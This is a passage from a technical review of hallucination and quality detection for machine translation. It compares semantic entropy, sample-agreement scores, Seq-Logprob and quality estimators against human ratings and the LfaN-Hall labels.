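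$$S_{\text{NLI}}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

The other asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score is the average over the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested the variants on 238 biographical passages by GPT-3, whose sentences annotators had marked as accurate, partly inaccurate or wholly inaccurate. Scores for whole passages correlated with the human labels at 0.78 for the prompted model, 0.74 for entailment, 0.65 for the rarest word and 0.58 for BERTScore. GPT-3's average log-probability reached 0.57, so comparing only the text of the samples could do considerably better than using the probabilities. But biographies suit this method because they are full of dates, places and jobs, which contradict each other across samples when the model makes them up.

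The entailment variant may work less well on translations because its formula drops the third class, "neither". A sentence about friendly hotel staff does not contradict a sentence about opening the windows, so an entailment model should choose "neither". If it gave "neither" 0.96, contradiction 0.03 and entailment 0.01, the formula would return 0.75, but swapping the two small numbers would change the result to 0.25. The score for a fully detached translation could therefore depend on a nearly meaningless difference between two small probabilities.

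### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to separate uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about wording. The method has three steps.

1. Sample $N$ outputs for the same input.
2. Group the outputs that mean the same thing. Two outputs share a meaning if each entails the other.
3. Add up the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Entailment must hold in both directions because one-way entailment allows one text to contain more information than the other. "The concert was cancelled last night" entails "The concert was cancelled", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the two go into different groups. The algorithm takes the outputs one by one and compares each with a single member of every existing group. If none matches, the output starts a new group.

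With $p(c)$ as the share of probability in group $c$, semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with a question about the capital of France. If the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, ordinary entropy over the three answers is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", there would be nothing to group and the entropy would stay at 0.94. For models whose probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues give a discrete version that performed about as well, in which $p(c)$ is the fraction of samples in group $c$.

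In question answering, semantic entropy detected wrong answers much better than entropy that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.790 and 0.691, respectively, across 30 combinations of model and task. The number of distinct meanings alone is also related to correctness. On a set of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 1.9 distinct meanings among ten answers when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

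Like D-Lex-Sim, semantic entropy is a score for the source sentence rather than for any particular translation of it. It is hard to classify as an internal or external detector because it relies on a separate trained model to judge entailment. That model only has to process the target language, whereas a quality estimation model has to process both the source and target languages.

### A worked example with ten samples

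Suppose three models translate the German sentence "Leider fiel das Konzert aus" ("Unfortunately, the concert was cancelled"). Each model outputs one translation and then generates ten samples.

The first model delivers a correct translation, and its samples are paraphrases:

- "Unfortunately, the concert was cancelled" (four times, and also the delivered translation)
- "Sadly, the concert did not take place" (three times)
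- "The concert was called off, unfortunately" (three times)

The second model hallucinates, and its samples diverge in meaning:

- "The staff were very friendly" (four times, and also the delivered translation)
- "The rooms were very clean" (three times)
- "The beds were very comfortable" (three times)

The third model outputs the wrong translation "The staff were very friendly", repeats it in nine samples, and produces the correct "Unfortunately, the concert was cancelled" in one.

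For word overlap, take the number of words two sentences share and divide it by the number of different words in the two together. "Unfortunately, the concert was cancelled" and "Sadly, the concert did not take place" share "the" and "concert" out of ten different words, so their overlap is 0.2. The first and third paraphrases have an overlap of 4/7, and the second and third 2/11. Ten samples make 45 pairs. For the first model, 12 of these pairs consist of identical sentences, and the mean is

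$$\frac{12 \times 1 + 12 \times 0.20 + 12 \times 0.57 + 9 \times 0.18}{45} = 0.51$$

Any two different sentences in the second model's samples share three of seven words ("the", "were" and "very"), so the mean over the 45 pairs is $(12 \times 1 + 33 \times 0.43)/45 = 0.58$. Semantic entropy here is the discrete version, calculated on the assumption that the entailment model classifies every pair correctly.

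| Ten samples | Mean overlap, all pairs | Mean overlap with delivered translation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrases | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Hallucinations with different meanings | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.09 |
| One hallucination nine times, one correct translation | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Word overlap ranks the correct translation as the least reliable of the three and the repeated hallucination as the most reliable. Semantic entropy orders the first two correctly by a wide margin. It also gives the repeated hallucination a higher risk than the paraphrases, but only because one of the ten samples is correct. If all ten had been about the staff, semantic entropy would have been 0 and both overlap scores would have been 1.

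The sentences are short and invented, and METEOR would score the paraphrases somewhat higher than simple overlap does, so the size of the differences means little. But each row shows a difficulty that also arises with real models.

### Valid paraphrases

Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, draw on Ott and colleagues to point out that spreading probability over many translations is not necessarily a fault, because the high-probability ones tend to be very similar in meaning. Scores that compare wording therefore penalise a model for wording the same meaning in different ways. Hallucinations that share a stock pattern, as the hotel sentences do, can score well on these measures because their wording is similar.

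Grouping by meaning deals with this only as well as the entailment model recognizes paraphrases. In the worked example, a model that failed to match "did not take place" with the other two paraphrases would produce groups of seven and three, and a semantic entropy of 0.61. If it matched none of them, the score would be 1.09, the same as for the diverging hallucinations. A strict judge could defend separating "did not take place" from the others, since a concert that did not take place might have been postponed. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which their method separated answers that gave a launch date as 1998 from answers that gave 1 October 1998, and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

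Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled outputs and found accuracies of 92.7% and 95.5% on two sets of questions. The outputs were English answers, mostly short, and both this model and the one in SelfCheckGPT were trained on an English entailment dataset. A translation system may produce Nepali or Yoruba, which have much less entailment training data. Kuhn and colleagues also attach the question to each answer so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent. In translation, the corresponding context is the source sentence, which a monolingual entailment model cannot process.

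Sentence embeddings are an alternative for languages without a good entailment model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) computes semantic entropy by grouping responses whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.75. However, Alansari and Luqman (2025) warn in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that embedding-based detectors can also perform worse in low-resource languages.

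Length causes trouble too. Two translations of a forty-word sentence may differ in one detail and agree on everything else, yet mutual entailment puts them in separate groups, just as it would two unrelated sentences. Farquhar and colleagues handle long texts by breaking them into individual claims and testing each claim. Cheng and Vlachos instead drop the groups and use degrees of similarity. For samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and a similarity $S$ between 0 and 1, one of their estimates is

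$$H_S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}S(y_i, y_j)\right)$$

If all samples have the same meaning and $S$ is 1 for every pair, each average is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 0. Basic semantic entropy is the special case in which $S$ is 1 for two outputs in the same group and 0 otherwise.

Cheng and Vlachos tested this on translation itself, with 128 samples per sentence. They measured how well each score followed the quality of the delivered translation, using CometKiwi's score as the standard instead of human ratings. The figures are rank correlations:

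| Score | English–German | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob, sign reversed | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Entropy over whole translations | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy, shared character and word sequences | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy, embeddings | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Embedding similarity between samples and delivered translation | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

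Comparing meaning did better than comparing surface form in all three directions, and comparing the samples with one another did slightly better than comparing them with the delivered translation. But the results in the last three rows depend on tuning. The cosine similarity between embeddings of different samples can consistently exceed 0.8, so Cheng and Vlachos raise the similarities to a power chosen on separate validation data. For the embedding-based entropy, this power ranged from about 55 to about 400. At 55, a similarity of 0.99 becomes 0.58 and one of 0.95 becomes 0.06. Without this step, the embedding-based entropy for English–German had a correlation of only 0.30, worse than Seq-Logprob.

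These results concern translation quality, and hallucination detection may need less precision. An embedding that misses the difference between "cancelled" and "postponed" could still detect detached hallucinations, because it would only have to distinguish a sentence about a cancelled concert from one about friendly staff. A coarse similarity measure would miss many more hallucinations under HalOmi's standard, which counts a translation as a hallucination if even one word is unsupported.

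### Repeated hallucinations

If a model gives the same wrong output every time, its samples agree, and no measure of their similarity can reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when outputs are consistently wrong. They intend it only for what they call confabulations, errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that vary with the wording of the prompt, which suggest guessing, from errors that persist, which may come from false information in the training data.

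Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem in question answering. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the model's preferred, incorrect answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since they selected the errors for their agreement. Their other findings are more informative. The AUROC of scores from token probabilities also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, so these simpler detectors offer little protection. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

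Translation hallucinations probably have a different cause from wrong answers to trivia questions, but they can also persist across samples. The German–English model that gave the hotel-staff sentence for two unrelated sources might repeat it in sample after sample. But Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that most of the hallucinations in their data were unstable, so a detector based on agreement can catch many of them.

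Raising the temperature might reduce the repetition but also worsen the samples when the model is right. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), which is about question answering, notes that more sampling or more aggressive decoding adds computation and instability, and proposes training the model to give more diverse outputs instead.

Another option is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another developer consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model made self-consistent errors. They trained a small classifier on the second model's hidden states as it processed the first model's answer, and combined it with a similar classifier for the first model. When trained and tested on the same kind of questions, the combination raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in all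 eight comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.08. This method needs labelled examples, which are scarce for translation.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) compares the outputs of the two models directly, and reports gains even when the second model is the weaker one. To save computation, it first measures agreement among the first model's own samples and uses the second model only when that agreement is intermediate. This works against the purpose here, because a hallucination that appears in all ten samples has perfect agreement and so would never be checked with the second model.

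Two models can also share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined difficult multiple-choice science questions that models from OpenAI and Anthropic both got wrong, and found that the models shared some confident errors. The evidence is thin, as one comparison used only 12 such questions and was not statistically significant. Still, many translation models learn from overlapping web text, so they could easily memorise the same sentences.

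### The cost of sampling

Unlike Seq-Logprob, every agreement score needs further outputs, and some also need another model to compare them. These are the numbers from the original studies:

| Score | Further outputs per input | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | None | None |
| D-Lex-Sim | 30 (ten nearly as good) | 435 pairs, by METEOR |
| MC-DSim | 10 | 10, by METEOR |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 20 | 20 per sentence, by an entailment model |
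| SelfCheckGPT, prompted model | 20 (four nearly as good) | 20 per sentence, by a language model |
| Semantic entropy (Farquhar and colleagues) | 10 | Up to 45 pairs in both directions, by a language model |
| Similarity-sensitive entropy | 128 | 8,128 pairs, by cosine similarity of embeddings |

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives five or ten outputs as typical for recent methods. The added computation depends on the decoding method. A single beam search with five candidates extends five partial translations at once, so ten plain samples require roughly twice as much computation. Ten dropout passes that each run a beam search require ten times as much as a single beam search. Running the passes in parallel reduces the waiting time but not the total computation.

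For ten samples, semantic entropy requires comparing at most 45 pairs, when every sample has a different meaning, and only nine when all agree. Kuhn and colleagues consider this computation small because their entailment model, which they put at 1.5 billion parameters, was much smaller than the 30-billion-parameter language model that generated the answers. But a dedicated translation model can be much smaller than that entailment model. The German–English model that Guerreiro and colleagues tested uses a standard design with well under 100 million parameters, so checking its samples with such an entailment model could take more computation than generating them. Embeddings scale better because the embedding model runs once per sample and only the quick cosine calculation runs for every pair.

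*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes a method that reduces the average number of samples by drawing fewer for sentences that need fewer. After each sample, the method updates its estimate of the semantic entropy and of how uncertain that estimate is, and it stops once the uncertainty is low enough. It also uses the probabilities of the sampled outputs. If one output has a probability of 0.6, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6, whatever the later samples are. On question answering, the method needed 59% of the usual number of samples to reach the same AUROC, and it gave useful estimates from a single sample.

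The saving could be smaller for translation, because a sentence's probability shrinks with every token, and a low probability is weak evidence of the total probability of its paraphrases.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the language model's hidden states, so it needs samples only during training. But a classifier that learns to reproduce semantic entropy also learns to give a low score to a hallucination that the model always repeats.

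## Human ratings of translation quality

In 2020, Fomicheva and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the two families. Professional translators rated the quality of machine translations, and the researchers measured how closely each uncertainty score followed the ratings. Several later studies use the same design. The raters did not have to decide whether a translation was a hallucination, so this evidence is about quality in general.

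### Six language pairs

The sentences came from Wikipedia and were 50 to 150 characters long, which excludes the very short inputs that caused problems for Seq-Logprob in HalOmi. The training data ranged from more than 22 million sentence pairs for English–German and English–Chinese to about 600,000 for Sinhala–English and Nepali–English. For German and Chinese, the researchers chose sentences that shared little wording with the training data because they needed enough bad translations to study.

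Raters used a scale from 0 to 100. A score up to 10 meant an incorrect translation, and 11 to 29 meant a few correct keywords but a different overall meaning. A score of 30 to 50 meant major mistakes, 51 to 69 meant an understandable translation with smaller errors, and 70 or more meant the translation closely preserved the meaning. Six translators from two companies scored each test sentence. If the scores within a company differed by more than 30 points, a score from another translator replaced the most divergent one. The researchers standardised each person's scores, since some people rate more harshly than others, and averaged them.

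The table shows Pearson correlations with these ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. D-TP is the average Seq-Logprob over 30 dropout passes, and D-Lex-Sim is the similarity among translations generated with dropout. The trained model is the better of two quality estimation models, both trained on 7,000 rated translations per pair.

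| Language pair | Middle half of ratings | Seq-Logprob | D-TP | D-Lex-Sim | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 26–78 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.513 | 0.473 |
| Nepali–English | 23–49 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.600 | 0.546 |
| Estonian–English | 41–89 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| Romanian–English | 50–92 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.763 |
| English–German | 81–93 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.172 | 0.273 |
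| English–Chinese | 59–79 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.371 |

D-Lex-Sim, which measures agreement among samples, beat Seq-Logprob in five of the six pairs, all but English–German. It beat D-TP, the dropout average, only in Sinhala and Nepali. D-Lex-Sim differs from Seq-Logprob both in using dropout and in comparing texts. D-TP uses dropout without comparing texts, yet it accounts for more than half of D-Lex-Sim's gain over Seq-Logprob in Sinhala and Nepali, and all of the gain in the other three pairs where D-Lex-Sim improved.

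The advantage of dropout fits the domain-shift test, in which D-TP fell on unfamiliar Estonian text while Seq-Logprob barely changed. In English–German, the standard deviation of the log-probabilities correlated with human ratings at 0.264, the highest of any uncertainty score, but it did slightly worse than Seq-Logprob in Nepali, Estonian and Romanian. Average token entropy did better than Seq-Logprob only in the two low-resource pairs, and the variance across dropout passes did worse than Seq-Logprob in every pair.

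### Why the correlations vary so much

Every method looks poor on English–German, including the trained model. Fomicheva and colleagues attribute this mainly to the ratings, because most of the German translations were good and there was little variation to predict. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a score equals the true quality plus random error. If the standard deviations of quality and error are $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$, the correlation between score and quality is

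$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If a score has a typical error of 20 points, its correlation with quality is 0.78 when quality has a standard deviation of 25 points, but only 0.45 when the standard deviation is 10, even though the score is equally accurate in both cases. So a correlation of 0.6 in one language and 0.2 in another doesn't mean that the score is three times as good at detecting the model's errors in the first.

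The ratings contain errors too. For English–German, two raters of the same sentence differed by 13.7 points on average, while the ratings for the middle half of the translations spanned only 12 points. Averaging six raters helps, but some of the variation in the ratings that the scores fail to predict probably comes from disagreement between raters.

The researchers give a different explanation for Sinhala and Nepali, where quality varied more but correlations were still below the best. These systems used larger models and had little training data, both of which can make a model's probabilities less reliable.

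The translation system also affects the result. In a smaller test, translators rated output from several Estonian–English systems on 400 sentences:

| System | Average rating | Correlation of Seq-Logprob with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, beam search | 58.9 | 0.482 |
| Standard model, random sampling | 42.0 | 0.533 |
| Older recurrent network | 43.6 | 0.502 |
| Four models combined | 61.2 | 0.538 |

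Sampling produced much worse translations than beam search, but the model's probabilities correlated better with their quality. The researchers think that sampling gives better-calibrated probabilities, though a wider spread of quality might also contribute. Combining four models improved both quality and correlation. On the same 400 sentences, D-TP reached a correlation of 0.526 with a single model, so dropout gave most of the benefit of training four. With longer training, quality as measured by METEOR levelled off, but its correlation with the model's probabilities declined, presumably because the model kept becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

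### A second run, and a combined model

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, ran the same scores on the development sets for these six pairs, which also have 1,000 sentences each. Their results are less favourable to agreement:

| Language pair | Seq-Logprob | D-TP | D-Lex-Sim | MC-DSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala–English | 0.444 | 0.482 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Nepali–English | 0.532 | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.423 |
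| Estonian–English | 0.487 | 0.620 | 0.517 | 0.498 |
| Romanian–English | 0.648 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| English–German | 0.206 | 0.216 | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| English–Chinese | 0.258 | 0.298 | 0.261 | 0.247 |

D-Lex-Sim beats Seq-Logprob in only three language pairs, two of them by less than 0.003, and never beats D-TP. MC-DSim, which compares the samples with the delivered translation, beats Seq-Logprob only in Estonian. The biggest change between the two studies is in Nepali, where the correlation for D-Lex-Sim fell from 0.600 to 0.462. With 1,000 sentences, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by 0.02 or 0.03, so the drop is more likely due to a difference in how the two teams ran the method. D-TP beats Seq-Logprob in all six pairs in both studies, but the evidence that agreement beats Seq-Logprob is much weaker.

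Wang and colleagues mainly aimed to improve a trained quality estimator by giving it uncertainty scores as extra inputs. The estimator uses XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to turn the source and translation into a vector. The researchers append the uncertainty scores to this vector, and a linear layer predicts the rating. They also tried adding the similarity of the source to the training data and the stability of the translation when some source words change. They chose the most useful inputs for each language pair on the development set.

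On the test sets, adding uncertainty scores to this kind of estimator raised its correlation with human ratings in every language pair, from 0.377 to 0.509 in English–German, from 0.739 to 0.802 in Estonian–English, and from 0.881 to 0.899 in Romanian–English. Both versions correlated far better than any uncertainty score alone, so the 2020 result that dropout scores could rival trained models soon no longer held.

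A score that predicts ratings poorly by itself may still be a useful input. In English–German, D-Lex-Sim had a correlation of only 0.176 on the development set, but adding it raised the estimator's correlation from 0.442 to 0.468, more than any other single set of inputs did. Wang and colleagues explain that XLM-R may already capture much of the information in the scores that do better on their own. However, the German results were unstable, and adding some inputs reduced the correlation to below 0.2.

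### Scoring other systems' translations

A translation model can also score a translation that it did not write, by computing the probability it would have given each token. This makes it an external detector, although the score is the same. Cheng and Vlachos tested this on human ratings from an extended release of the same dataset. They again used embeddings to compare the delivered translation with samples from their own model. These are Pearson correlations:

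| Score | English–German | Estonian–English | Nepali–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.396 | 0.567 | 0.356 |
| Average token entropy, sign reversed | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.254 |
| Embedding similarity, untuned | 0.322 | 0.540 | 0.550 |
| Embedding similarity, tuned | 0.438 | 0.663 | 0.579 |
| CometKiwi | 0.705 | 0.852 | 0.783 |

Agreement now beats Seq-Logprob in all three pairs, including English–German, but without tuning it does so only in Nepali. Comparing meaning rather than wording probably helps, as it did when CometKiwi supplied the quality labels. Whatever the similarity measure, though, even a perfect translation gets a poor score if the scoring model's samples differ widely in meaning, because no translation can be close to most of them.

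In *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, Dinh and Niehues (2025) try to account for multiple valid wordings without drawing samples. At each step, they sort the tokens by probability and find the last sharp drop. The tokens above the drop form a dominant cluster. If the chosen token is in the cluster, it receives the cluster's total probability instead of its own. For example, if a model gives "sofa" and "couch" 0.48 each, either word scores 0.96.

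They had two translation models score the output of the best and worst English–German systems from a 2022 competition, and compared the scores with human ratings. For the larger model, the average correlation was 0.258 for the cluster score, 0.235 for token entropy, and 0.067 for sequence probability. Sequence probability is not adjusted for length, so its low correlation is weak evidence about Seq-Logprob. CometKiwi averaged 0.328, with 0.453 on the worst system's output and 0.202 on the best system's, another sign that good translations are hard to rank.

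### Language models as translators

The best results for language models come from the Tower family, which specialises in translation. Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, compared human ratings from 2022 with the average log-probability these models gave to the translations. For English–German, the rank correlation rose from about 0.515 to 0.54 as they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on more good translations. Using a 13-billion-parameter model made little difference.

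Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) achieved a larger improvement in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. They generated 16 translations of each of about 2,000 sentences, scored them with a large version of CometKiwi, and trained the language model so that its log-probabilities correlated with those scores. The trained 13-billion-parameter model predicted the human ratings better than the standard CometKiwi. But its probabilities no longer reflect only its own uncertainty, because it learned from a quality estimator trained on human ratings.

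Wu and Monz then entered a calibrated Gemma 3 model in a 2025 competition for evaluation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test data included output from around 20 translation systems per language pair. Wu and Monz expected difficulty because the same model had entered the translation competition, and it gave disproportionately high scores to its own translations. A uniform increase in those scores wouldn't affect an internal detector, which only ranks translations from one model. But Wu and Monz's earlier test contained no translations by the model itself, so it doesn't show how well the score ranks a model's own output.

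*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on their own output, one token at a time. For two conventional translation models, mBART-50 and NLLB, the errors were tokens that human editors had changed. For Aya 23, a language model with 35 billion parameters, the errors were passages that annotators had marked as wrong. The paper measures performance by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The average precision of a random score equals the share of tokens that are errors.

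| Score | mBART-50 | NLLB | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variance across dropout passes | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| Best trained model | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

The language model's probabilities carry information about its errors, but most of the tokens they flag are acceptable. Dropout variance was the best internal score wherever Sarti and colleagues could test it, though Fomicheva and colleagues had found it weak for whole sentences. Perhaps averaging over a sentence hides instability in a few words. Aya has no dropout in its layers, so the method cannot be applied to it in the usual form.

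NLLB's translations had up to six sets of edits. Comparing one editor's changes with the others' gave an average precision of 0.28, not far above that of dropout variance. With only one set of edits, the confidence intervals of the better scores largely overlapped, so the ranking of methods could depend on who did the editing.

These tests of language models support using probabilities as a rough guide to quality. None of them includes agreement among samples, so they don't show whether it would be a better guide.

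### Hallucinations on a quality scale

A low rating doesn't show that a translation is a hallucination. Lavie and colleagues illustrate their scoring task with an Italian sentence meaning "We don't speak Italian", which was translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and given 25%. Each error is a failed attempt to translate something in the source, so this is a mistranslation. A strongly detached hallucination could get the same score on the scale that Fomicheva's raters used. The sentence about "a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri" is harder to classify, since "Tanzeri" may be an attempt at "Tanganyika", but the raters only had to judge how bad the translation was.

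Correlation also gives little weight to rare events. Suppose that 990 ordinary translations have ratings and scores that each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.6, and that ten hallucinations are added with ratings three standard deviations below the mean. A score that places the hallucinations three standard deviations towards the risky end has an overall correlation of 0.63. A score that misses them, giving them all an average value, has an overall correlation of 0.57. If this second score had a correlation of 0.7 on the ordinary translations, its overall correlation would be 0.67, and it would look better than the first.

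This problem is probably less severe for low-resource languages, where hallucinations can be much more common. A quarter of the Nepali translations were rated about 23 or below, so D-Lex-Sim's good result on Nepali in the first study may partly reflect an ability to find detached output. Without hallucination labels, we cannot separate this from an ability to find other kinds of bad translations.

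An example from Dinh and Niehues shows that a score that generally follows translation quality better than the raw probabilities can still be worse at detecting a hallucination. A small speech translation model turned a Chinese sentence about how something gave us trains, cars and other vehicles into "There we have it." After "There we", the model's dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", all common English continuations unrelated to the source. The cluster score adds their probabilities together, which makes the hallucination look more reliable.

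## Human labels of hallucinations from one German-English system

People have to label hallucinations by hand to test whether a score detects them rather than bad translations in general. Guerreiro and colleagues had translations from a single German–English model labelled this way. Their dataset, LfaN-Hall, allows a direct comparison of Seq-Logprob with MC-DSim, and later papers have used it to test other detectors.

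### Building LfaN-Hall

The researchers started with 5.8 million German–English sentence pairs from WMT18, a 2018 translation competition, leaving out a large collection of web text called ParaCrawl. They trained a 77-million-parameter Transformer, the standard design for translation models, on two thirds of the pairs. They kept the remaining third for analysis and removed pairs that a filtering tool flagged as poor matches, which left about 1.3 million. They filtered these pairs because a translation can score very badly when its reference is wrong.

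Nobody could read 1.3 million translations, so the researchers used ten methods to pick candidates:

- the reference-based measures COMET and chrF, and COMET-QE, a quality estimation model
- Seq-Logprob and MC-DSim
- two attention measures: the share of attention on the marker that ends the source sentence, and the share of source words that receive very little attention
- two rules, one for phrases repeated within a translation and one for identical translations of different sources
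- a classifier trained to spot hallucinated words

For each method, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and sampled another 250 from roughly the worst 0.4%, or about 5,000 translations. The methods often picked the same translations, and the final set has 3,415.

Two professional translators labelled the set after passing a test and attending three hours of tutorials. They decided whether each translation was correct and, if not, answered yes-or-no questions about oscillation, strong detachment, full detachment, missing content and mistranslated names. Both labelled the same 400 translations to check their agreement. Their kappa score (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation but only 0.45 for strong detachment. They often disagreed about whether a translation that keeps part of its source was different enough to count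 as strongly detached, so no detector can match those labels perfectly.

The optimal transport paper by Guerreiro and colleagues gives these totals:

| Label | Translations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached hallucination | 118 | 3.5% |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 90 | 2.6% |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 86 | 2.5% |
| Other error | 1,073 | 31.4% |
| Correct | 2,048 | 60.0% |

One paper counts 294 hallucinations in this dataset. Dale and colleagues count 323, along with 1,044 other errors. Both papers have the same number of correct translations, so 29 translations must have moved from "other error" to "hallucination" in Dale and colleagues' count. Neither paper explains the change. It may come from translations with more than one label, such as a wrong name and strong detachment. Dale and colleagues use the most severe label when they need a single one, and the other paper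 may have treated some of these cases differently.

*Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) gives a third set of figures. It lists 218 detached hallucinations instead of 208, which brings the total to 3,425, ten more than the dataset contains. According to the paper, some strongly detached translations are also oscillatory, so the total may count ten of them twice. These differences hardly affect the overall results. Seq-Logprob has an AUROC of 83.4 with 294 hallucinations and 83.0 with 323.

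### Seq-Logprob against MC-DSim

Guerreiro and colleagues compared the methods by how many of the labelled hallucinations fell in the worst 0.4% of each method's scores.

Seq-Logprob did best among the methods that need no reference translation, and about as well as COMET, which needs one. The measure of neglected source words came next. MC-DSim found a good proportion of the hallucinations, but fewer than Seq-Logprob. Both uncertainty scores found more than twice as many as COMET-QE.

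Seq-Logprob also flagged most of the hallucinations that MC-DSim found, so MC-DSim added little. For this model and threshold, measuring agreement among samples did not justify generating ten extra translations per sentence.

The comparison doesn't show how the two would rank at other thresholds. AUROC would, but the three later papers that report it for this dataset (Guerreiro et al., Dale et al. and Himmi et al.) all leave out MC-DSim, and its AUROC seems not to have been published. The optimal transport paper used only the two best internal detectors from the first study as baselines, which did not include MC-DSim.

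This test also covers only one kind of agreement score. MC-DSim uses METEOR, which mostly compares wording, and Cheng and Vlachos found that comparing meaning predicted translation quality much better. A version of MC-DSim with sentence embeddings might narrow or even close the gap, but none of these papers tested one.

MC-DSim was much better at detecting hallucinations than less severe errors. Guerreiro and colleagues take this as evidence that hallucinations are more unstable than other errors. The similarity measure probably also contributes to the difference. A translation that gets one name wrong can still share nearly all its words with the alternatives, but a hallucination about hotel staff shares almost none with a correct translation about mobile phones.

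The methods designed for hallucinations mostly did worse than the uncertainty scores. The rule for repeated phrases made no false alarms but missed more than half of the oscillatory hallucinations. The rule for identical translations found only a few hallucinations and flagged many correct translations. Almost all translations with unusually high attention on the end marker were correct, although earlier work had treated this pattern as typical of hallucination. The classifier also flagged mostly correct translations. It was trained on fluent sentences with a few words replaced, which don't look much like a real system's hallucinations.

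### Ordinary errors and hallucinations need different rankings

COMET-QE is a good measure of translation quality but a poor hallucination detector. It detected ordinary translation errors about as well as COMET, even without a reference, and most of the translations it flagged were wrong. But very few of them were hallucinations, and it missed almost all fully detached hallucinations. It did well only on oscillatory hallucinations, where it again matched COMET.

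Earlier researchers often required a suspicious translation to also have a low quality score, to avoid flagging good translations. With COMET-QE as the quality score, this requirement would discard nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob found.

Dale and colleagues plotted the scores for each type of translation and found that COMET-QE did not separate hallucinations from less severe errors. Seq-Logprob gave ordinary errors much the same scores as correct translations, but its scores for fully detached hallucinations were clearly different. A user who wants to find every bad translation should therefore prefer a different score from one who wants to find only hallucinations.

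The advantage of Seq-Logprob over COMET-QE depends on the threshold. Seq-Logprob has a higher AUROC (83.0 against 70.2), but when each method's threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations, its precision is 13.9%, compared with 14.2% for COMET-QE. Seq-Logprob ranks many hallucinations near the top of the list but some far down, and catching those means also flagging many translations that are not hallucinations.

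CometKiwi, a newer quality estimation model, reaches an AUROC of 87.0. According to the optimal transport paper, it may have improved on COMET-QE because its training data included hallucinations and other very bad translations, which COMET-QE's mostly lacked.

### Source contribution, attention and sentence similarity

Later papers tested three other ways of measuring detachment from the source.

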